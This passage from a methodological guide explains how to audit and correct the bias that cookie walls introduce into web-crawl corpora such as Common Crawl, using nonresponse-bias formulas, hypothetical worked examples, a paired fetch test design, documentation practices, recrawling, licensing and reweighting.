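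Many missing articles will have more than one possible cause. The auditor should record the first match as the cause and note any others separately. A site gets a single label only if one cause accounts for at least 80% of its missing articles. Otherwise, it counts as "mixed". The 80% threshold is arbitrary, so the auditor should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

In the following invented audit, 1,000 articles are missing from a group of newspapers that all have cookie walls.

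| Cause | Articles |
|---|---|
| Later processing | 120 |
| Cookie wall | 150 |
| Bot blocking | 60 |
| Other response | 40 |
| Robots.txt | 400 |
| Removal request | 50 |
| Not requested | 120 |
| Unknown | 60 |

The stored evidence supports attributing 150 of the 1,000 missing articles to cookie walls, or at most 210 if the walls also account for every article whose cause is unknown. An auditor who relied only on the list of cookie-wall sites would attribute all 1,000 to the walls.

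The notes on other causes help estimate how many articles cookie walls would block if those causes were removed. Suppose that 250 of the 400 articles under "Robots.txt" are on sites that sent CCBot consent pages before disallowing it. If those publishers dropped their robots.txt rules, CCBot would probably receive consent pages again. Cookie walls would then block these 250 articles as well as the 150 they kept out of this crawl, for a total of 400.

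## Estimating, reporting and correcting the effect on a corpus

Suppose an auditor has traced 150 missing articles to cookie walls. To estimate how much their loss has biased the corpus, the auditor must combine the share of articles that are missing with how much those articles differ from the rest.

### The bias formula

Survey researchers face the same problem when some people don't answer. Let Y be the true mean of some quantity in the target population, such as the share of articles about politics. Let m be the share of the population that is missing, and let Y_o and Y_m be the means of the observed and missing parts. The true mean is a weighted average of the two:

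Y = (1 − m) Y_o + m Y_m

Subtracting this from Y_o gives the bias, which is the observed mean minus the true mean:

Y_o − Y = m (Y_o − Y_m)

The bias is zero if nothing is missing, or if the missing part has the same mean as the observed part. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) warns that response rates can mislead as a measure of how representative a survey is. A lower response rate increases the potential for bias but does not necessarily increase the bias.

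The formula can be applied to Lawenda's random sample of sites from the Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 reachable sites, 5,777 (74%) were not on the list of domains taken from Common Crawl. Among the listed sites, 2.94% opted out of AI training, compared with 4.78% of the others. The formula gives 0.74 × (2.94 − 4.78), or about −1.4 percentage points, which matches the difference between the list's 2.94% and the full sample's 4.30%. A researcher who used only the listed sites would underestimate the opt-out rate by about a third.

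This is the closest published work to a direct measurement of the effect of cookie walls, but it counts domain opt-outs rather than text. The difference it found came from sites that block CCBot in robots.txt.

When the quantity is a share, the formula also bounds the bias without any information about the missing articles. Y_m is between 0 and 1, so the bias is between m(Y_o − 1) and mY_o. If 3% of the target is missing and politics makes up 40% of the observed articles, the bias is between −1.8 and +1.2 percentage points. If an error of that size wouldn't matter, the auditor can stop there.

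The formula covers exclusion only. Distortion makes the observed values themselves wrong, so the auditor has to estimate that error separately.

### An illustration with 1,000 sites

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 popular sites, 100 are news sites and 85 have cookie walls, including 21 of the news sites. The number of walled sites matches the measured rate for the German top 1,000, and the number of walled news sites roughly matches the measured share of news among walled sites, but the total of 100 news sites is an assumption.

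| Walled sites lost | Sites left | News sites left | News share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| One in ten, at random | 991.5 | 97.9 | 9.9% |
| Three in ten, at random | 974.5 | 93.7 | 9.6% |
| All | 915 | 79 | 8.6% |

Some site counts are fractional because they are averages over many random draws. News makes up 24.7% of the missing sites, so for the last row the formula gives 0.085 × (8.6 − 24.7), or −1.4 points.

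Losing all 85 sites is an unlikely worst case, since most cookie walls seem to cover text that the server has already sent. Nobody has measured the real loss rate, so the two middle rows are also assumptions. The result depends heavily on the loss rate, and the news share barely changes if CCBot misses only a tenth of the walled sites.

### Sites and tokens

Models train on tokens, and the number of tokens per site varies widely. Suppose each of the 21 walled news sites has 10 million tokens, each of the other 79 news sites has 3 million, and each of the 900 remaining sites has 1 million. News then makes up 447 million of 1,347 million tokens, or 33.2%. If the crawler loses all 85 walled sites, news makes up 237 million of 1,073 million, or 22.1%. The news share falls by 11.1 percentage points when measured in tokens, compared with 1.4 points when measured in sites.

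Token weights can also reverse the direction of the change. If the walled news sites were small local titles with 200,000 tokens each, losing all the walled sites would raise the news share from 21.1% to 22.1%. The other 64 walled sites would account for more of the lost text than the news sites.

The two counts can differ widely. According to Lawenda, Longpre and colleagues found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains. An auditor should therefore report the missing share by both counts.

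The token weights have to come from the target population, not the crawl. A newspaper that sent CCBot mostly consent pages will have few tokens in the crawl, so weighting by those tokens would make its missing articles look unimportant. A better weight is the number of articles in the newspaper's sitemap multiplied by the average length of a sample of those articles.

### Why a larger corpus doesn't help

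Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but bias does not. A bias of 0.13 points on a true share of 10%, roughly the one-in-ten case above, would be hidden by random error in a sample of 10,000 documents, where the standard error is 0.3 points. With a million documents, the standard error is 0.03 points and the bias is more than four times as large. With 100 million, the bias is more than 40 times the standard error, and a confidence interval calculated in the usual way would almost always exclude the true value.

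Statisticians call this the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, quotes the usual summary: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In that poll, states with larger samples had larger errors in the predicted vote for Donald Trump.

The paradox affects how an auditor should report the bias. The *Statistical Standards* of NCES, the American government's education statistics agency, suggest two measures, the ratio of the bias to the standard error and its ratio to the reported mean. For a corpus, the first ratio mostly reflects the number of documents, so the second is more useful. In the worst case above, it is −1.4 / 8.6, so the corpus understates the news share by about 16% of the reported figure.

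### Checking archives against a known population

*Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* notes that estimating bias usually requires a trusted outside source or detailed information about the whole population. Web archive researchers have tried several such sources, and their results depend heavily on which one they use.

Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, took addresses from the web directory DMOZ, the bookmarking site Delicious, the link shortener Bitly and search engine indexes. Depending on the source, between 35% and 90% of the addresses had at least one copy in a public archive. In a follow-up, AlSum, Weigle and colleagues (2013), in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language*, found that the Internet Archive held more than 95% of their DMOZ samples. But the Internet Archive uses DMOZ to find addresses,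 so the test partly compared the archive with its own source. The researchers also shortened every address to its host name, so a newspaper could count as covered even if the archive held only its front page.

Hale, Blank and Alexander (2017), in *Live versus Archive*, avoided both problems by studying one site in depth. They listed every London attraction on TripAdvisor's British site, using its sitemaps, and compared the list with the Internet Archive's copies up to May 2013. The archive held pages for 340 attractions, at most 24% of those on the site at the time.

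The archived pages were also unrepresentative. Museums made up 20.8% of the archived attractions but 11.8% of those on the live site, while nightlife made up 11.2% of the archived attractions and 18.1% of the live ones. Archived attractions had more reviews and higher ratings on average, although their rank on the site did not differ significantly. The same missing pages can therefore bias some measures and leave others almost unchanged.

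The makeup of the missing pages can be calculated from the bias formula. For their comparison, Hale and colleagues used the 303 of the 1,409 archived attractions that were still on the live site, so about 78% were missing. With m = 0.78, a bias of 9.0 points means that museums made up only about 9% of the missing attractions.

A cookie-wall audit can follow the same method, with publishers' sitemaps as the population. However, Common Crawl also uses sitemaps to find pages, so they may leave out the articles that CCBot was least likely to discover. Sitemaps also change over time. When Hale and colleagues collected the live data from TripAdvisor in 2015, 37 of the archived attractions were no longer on the site. For an old crawl, a press database or a publisher's own records would be a better source than today's sitemap.

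*The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of archived German websites, points out that a random sample of a crawl has the crawl's own biases. Such a sample therefore cannot replace an outside source.

### A paired test

The auditor could measure the effect of cookie walls more directly with a new experiment, fetching the same articles in four ways on sites with cookie walls and on similar sites without them.

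| Fetch | Resembles | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fetch that discards cookies | CCBot | (baseline) |
| Plain fetch that keeps cookies during the visit | Heritrix | Text that the site sends only to clients that return cookies |
| Browser before consent | A visitor who ignores the prompt | Text that scripts load or remove |
| Browser after consent | A visitor who accepts | Text that the site withholds until acceptance |

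The auditor runs all four from both the EU and the United States, for eight fetches per article. Both locations should use the same kind of network, because if one used a data center and the other a home connection, differences in bot blocking could be mistaken for an effect of location.

*RegTrack* (2026), a study of how tracking differs between countries, offers a good model for the browser fetches. The study ran every visit in a fresh container, so that no cookies carried over, and visited each site ten times without clicking and ten times with an automated click on "accept". The click worked on 91% to 95% of the sites with banners. The study counted failed clicks as visits without a click, but a test of missing text should report them separately. Otherwise, consent would seem to make no difference on sites whose walls the program couldn't open.

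*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) explains that a visitor who ignores a consent banner has refused consent in Germany or Spain but has opted in by default in California. Before the visitor answers the banner, a page loaded in the United States may therefore already behave as it would in Europe after the visitor consents.

The auditor should pair each walled site with a site in the same country and language that has similar popularity and subject matter. Both sites should allow CCBot in robots.txt. Ideally, the partner should have an ordinary consent banner from the same software supplier, so that the main difference is whether a visitor can refuse for free. The auditor should choose articles without a subscription paywall from sitemaps or press databases instead of search results, which may over-represent articles that crawlers can read.

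The test needs three measurements for each fetch:

- **Article text.** Take the article from the browser after consent as the reference, and calculate the share of its five-word sequences that the other fetch contains. If the plain fetch returns only a 60-word summary of a 600-word article, the score is about 10%. Extra consent text doesn't lower the score, so it needs a separate word count.
- **Language.** Detect the language of the whole page and of the article alone. A difference suggests that a prompt or menu in another language could mislead a language filter.
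- **Page type.** Label the response as an article, shell, consent page, bot block or error, using the stored HTML.

Suppose a plain fetch from the United States misses the text of 15% of the articles on walled sites and 5% of those on their unwalled partners. Scripts, errors and other causes presumably account for about 5 percentage points on both kinds of site, so the estimated effect of the walls is 10 points. An auditor who tested only the walled sites would have attributed all 15 points to the walls.

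Where Common Crawl has a recent capture of a test article, the auditor should compare it with the plain fetch, which only imitates CCBot.

### How many sites to test

To detect a difference between two loss rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

sites. For loss rates of 5% and 15%, that is 138 walled sites and 138 partners. For 5% and 10%, it is 432 of each. The published lists contain enough walled sites for either test if the auditor pools countries, but not for most countries on their own. With the 38 or so French sites in the largest pooled list, the test would reliably detect an effect only if walled sites lost about 28% of their articles and the partners lost 5%.

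Testing more articles per site adds little information, because a site usually treats its articles alike. With k articles per site and a correlation r between their results, the effective sample size is the total number of articles divided by 1 + (k − 1)r. If r = 0.8, five articles from each of 138 sites (690 in total) provide about as much information as 164 independent articles. The extra articles are still useful because they reveal sites that gate only some sections.

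The analysis should compare the two sites within each pair. In a hypothetical result with 138 pairs and one article per site, only the walled site loses its article in 20 pairs, only its partner does in 6, both do in one, and neither does in the rest. The loss rate is therefore (20 − 6) / 138, or about 10 percentage points, higher for walled sites, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. This is good evidence of an effect because the interval excludes zero, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how large the effect is.

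### Changes between visits

A page can change between two fetches for reasons unrelated to consent. Hale and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 26% of the pages that users reopened within an hour had changed, and 69% of those they reopened within a day. Those figures include front pages and probably many small changes outside the main text, so articles should be more stable. But an auditor who made the plain fetches on Monday and the browser visits on Friday could still mistake edits for an effect of the wall.

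The auditor can reduce this problem by using articles that are at least a few days old and making all eight fetches of an article within an hour, in random order. Repeating the first fetch at the end shows how much the article changed while the method stayed the same. If 2% of these repeats differ enough to count as a loss, differences of about 2% between the other fetches are weak evidence that the method had an effect.

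Random order also guards against bias from metered paywalls. A site that counts visits by IP address might withhold the article from the last few fetches. If the browser always came last, the auditor would wrongly attribute the missing text to the browser. Spreading a site's articles over several days would keep most tests below the limit and reduce the load on the server.

### From the test to the corpus

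The auditor must convert the test's loss rate for walled sites into a share of the target population. Suppose walled sites supply 30% of the words in that population, and cookie walls cause a loss of 10 points on those sites. The missing share is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. If politics makes up 60% of the missing articles and 40% of the observed ones, the walls reduce the observed share of politics by 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 points. Using the paired test's interval of 3 to 17 points, the reduction ranges from roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points.

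This calculation assumes that large and small sites lose text at the same rate. If the biggest newspapers are the most likely to enforce their walls on the server, the auditor should weight the loss rate by each site's word count. The calculation also assumes that cookie walls are the only cause of missing text. When robots.txt rules or bot blocking have removed other articles, the auditor should calculate each topic's share twice, once from what the crawler collected and once with the wall-blocked articles added back.

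### What a crawl report should record

An outsider cannot estimate, report or correct the effect without knowing how the crawl worked, and archives often fail to record that. In *If These Crawls Could Talk*, Maemura, Worby and colleagues (2018) studied three web collections at the University of Toronto. One of them, on Canadian political parties, began as a pilot in 2005. By the time of the study, four librarians had managed it, and nobody had recorded why the original "political interest groups" had been included.

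In the weeks before the 2015 federal election, the Liberal Party's publishing software blocked the same collection's crawler from every candidate page because it had wrongly classified the crawler's requests as a security threat. The librarian learned this by contacting the party's web team, which then unblocked the crawler by hand. Without the librarian's explanation, a researcher might have concluded that the party was hiding its candidates from the archive.

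Maemura and colleagues propose recording three kinds of information: decisions about scope, events during the crawl, and the legal and institutional context. A cookie-wall audit needs all three. The table adapts their proposal, with entries from an invented crawl.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | News articles readable in Germany without payment, May 2026 |
| Source of addresses | Publishers' sitemaps and links from front pages |
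| Dates and vantage point | 4 to 18 May 2026, data center in Virginia |
| Software and headers | Crawler version, user agent, language header "en-US" |
| Cookies | None kept |
| Scripts and blockers | No scripts, no ad blocker |
| Consent prompts | No answer given |
| Robots.txt and removal requests | Followed in full; 14 publishers left out on request |
| Unplanned events | One publisher began to block the crawler on 9 May |
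| Results by site | Numbers of articles, consent pages, redirects to consent hosts, bot blocks and addresses not requested |
| Text processing | Extractor and filter versions, with words removed by language |
| Estimated effect | Missing share by sites and by words, and the bias with its interval, before and after any correction |

For cookie walls, the results by site matter most, because a total for the whole crawl would hide that a newspaper returned only consent pages. The report should also include small exclusion rules. One Toronto collection skipped Twitter addresses containing "lang=", the kind of link that caused archived timelines to appear in Kannada. That rule may explain why the collection's Twitter pages differ from another archive's.

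Corpus builders already have a format for such records. Machine learning researchers developed Datasheets for Datasets, a list of 57 questions in seven sections covering a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Describing Collections with Datasheets for Datasets* (Maemura and Byrne, 2023) reports on workshops where participants sorted the questions by how much they mattered for web archives. The resulting *Datasheets for Web Archives Toolkit* includes a question guide and a blank template. Questions about cookies and consent prompts would fit under collection.

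However, a datasheet doesn't make the data easy to check. Talboom and Kocsis (2025), in *Digital Healing*, wrote a datasheet for a collection of archived health websites and concluded that datasets and documentation alone were not enough to make the collection accessible to a wider audience. For cookie walls, the auditor should publish the table of results by site as a searchable file, along with a few stored examples of each type of response.

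Baack recommends that Common Crawl document its biases more prominently. Common Crawl's published indexes already hold many of the raw counts, but a clear, current statement of how CCBot handles cookies would help auditors.

### Recrawling the missing pages

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing articles in what archivists call a patch crawl. After the main crawl, they list the pages it missed and fetch them separately. For walled sites, this would require a different cookie setting or the publisher's permission, since repeating the same request would probably return the same consent page.

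A patch crawl works best soon after the original. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that about 65% of 27.3 million sampled addresses were dead when researchers checked them in 2023. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025) describes the sample, which came from archived HTML pages dating from 1996 to 2021. Many were therefore old, and recent news articles should survive better. But newspapers that close or redesign their sites can take years of articles offline at once, which would leave a new gap in the recrawled text.

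Archived copies can fill some of those gaps. For *You Call This Archaeology?*, Hantke, Calzavara and colleagues (2023) requested copies of the home pages of 5,000 popular domains from July 2022. The Internet Archive returned 4,061, of which 3,713 dated from within six weeks of the requested day. Using other archives as well added almost nothing. Home pages are the easiest pages to find, though. The archive's crawler may also have received the same consent page as CCBot, so each copy needs checking.

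Recrawled articles are also collected later than the rest of the corpus and may include corrections or updates, so each one should carry its own collection date.

### Licensing: the example of GPT-NL

A publisher can also supply its articles directly, which avoids consent prompts, bot blocking and text extraction. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model project funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, is one example. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper et al., 2026) describes 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that anyone may download. The project trained its model on this text and about 25 billion more Dutch tokens obtained through agreements with the national consortium of news publishers and other partners.

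The project left out most of Common Crawl because of copyright, not cookie walls. Europe's copyright rules let publishers opt out by any machine-readable means, and no available tool could reliably detect every form of opt-out, so the project kept only pages with a permissive licence. In seven crawls, van Oort and colleagues, with their partners, found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens with some Creative Commons licence, but strict checks reduced this to 37 million words.

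As a result, municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion tokens, or 39% of the Dutch text in the public corpus, and machine-translated YouTube transcripts supply another 17%. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the public corpus contains less recent information about the world than web-based corpora do, and say that the licensed text is meant to compensate. The training data for a model trained only on the public part would contain far more text about local government than a Dutch newspaper reader encounters.

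Licensing therefore replaces selection by the crawler with selection by negotiation. A national consortium probably reaches more publishers than separate deals would, but it could still miss small outlets that don't belong to it. The project will release only metadata about the licensed text, so an outside auditor can't compare the licensed articles with those missing from Common Crawl. The published figures also don't show how much of the 25 billion tokens is news.

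### Why reweighting can't restore missing text

Reweighting is the remedy that takes the least work, because it needs no new text. The builder gives under-represented groups more weight by showing their documents to the model more often. In the worst case of the 1,000-site example, news fell from 10% of sites to 8.6%. Giving each remaining news site a weight of 1.16 and every other site 0.985 brings news back to 10%.

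But the 79 remaining news sites now represent all 100. Suppose politics makes up 60% of the articles on the 21 walled sites and 20% on the others, and all news sites publish equally. The true share of politics in news is 28.4%, but its share of the news in the reweighted corpus is still 20%. The builder could correct this too by giving political articles extra weight, but only after learning what the walled sites publish. Even then, the model would just train on other newspapers' political articles more often, and any investigation published only by a walled newspaper would still be missing.

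*Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023), a paper on business surveys, goes further and states that this kind of bias can't be corrected without data from the people who didn't respond. That is too strict for averages, because group weights remove the bias if missing and observed articles within each group have the same mean. However, the observed articles can't show whether they do.

Large weights also make memorisation more likely. If a crawler lost 90% of a country's news, restoring its share would mean showing the model each surviving article ten times, which adds no new facts. Reweighting could not restore any of the news if the crawler had lost all of it.

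A small follow-up sample can show whether reweighting is reasonable. The auditor picks 200 of the missing articles at random, reads them in a browser after accepting cookies, and records their topics. If 60% are about politics, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, far smaller than the gap between 60% and the 20% on the open sites. If the two shares are close, weights by site type are probably adequate for measuring topics, and the builder can reserve recrawling and licensing for newspapers whose reporting has no substitute in the corpus.
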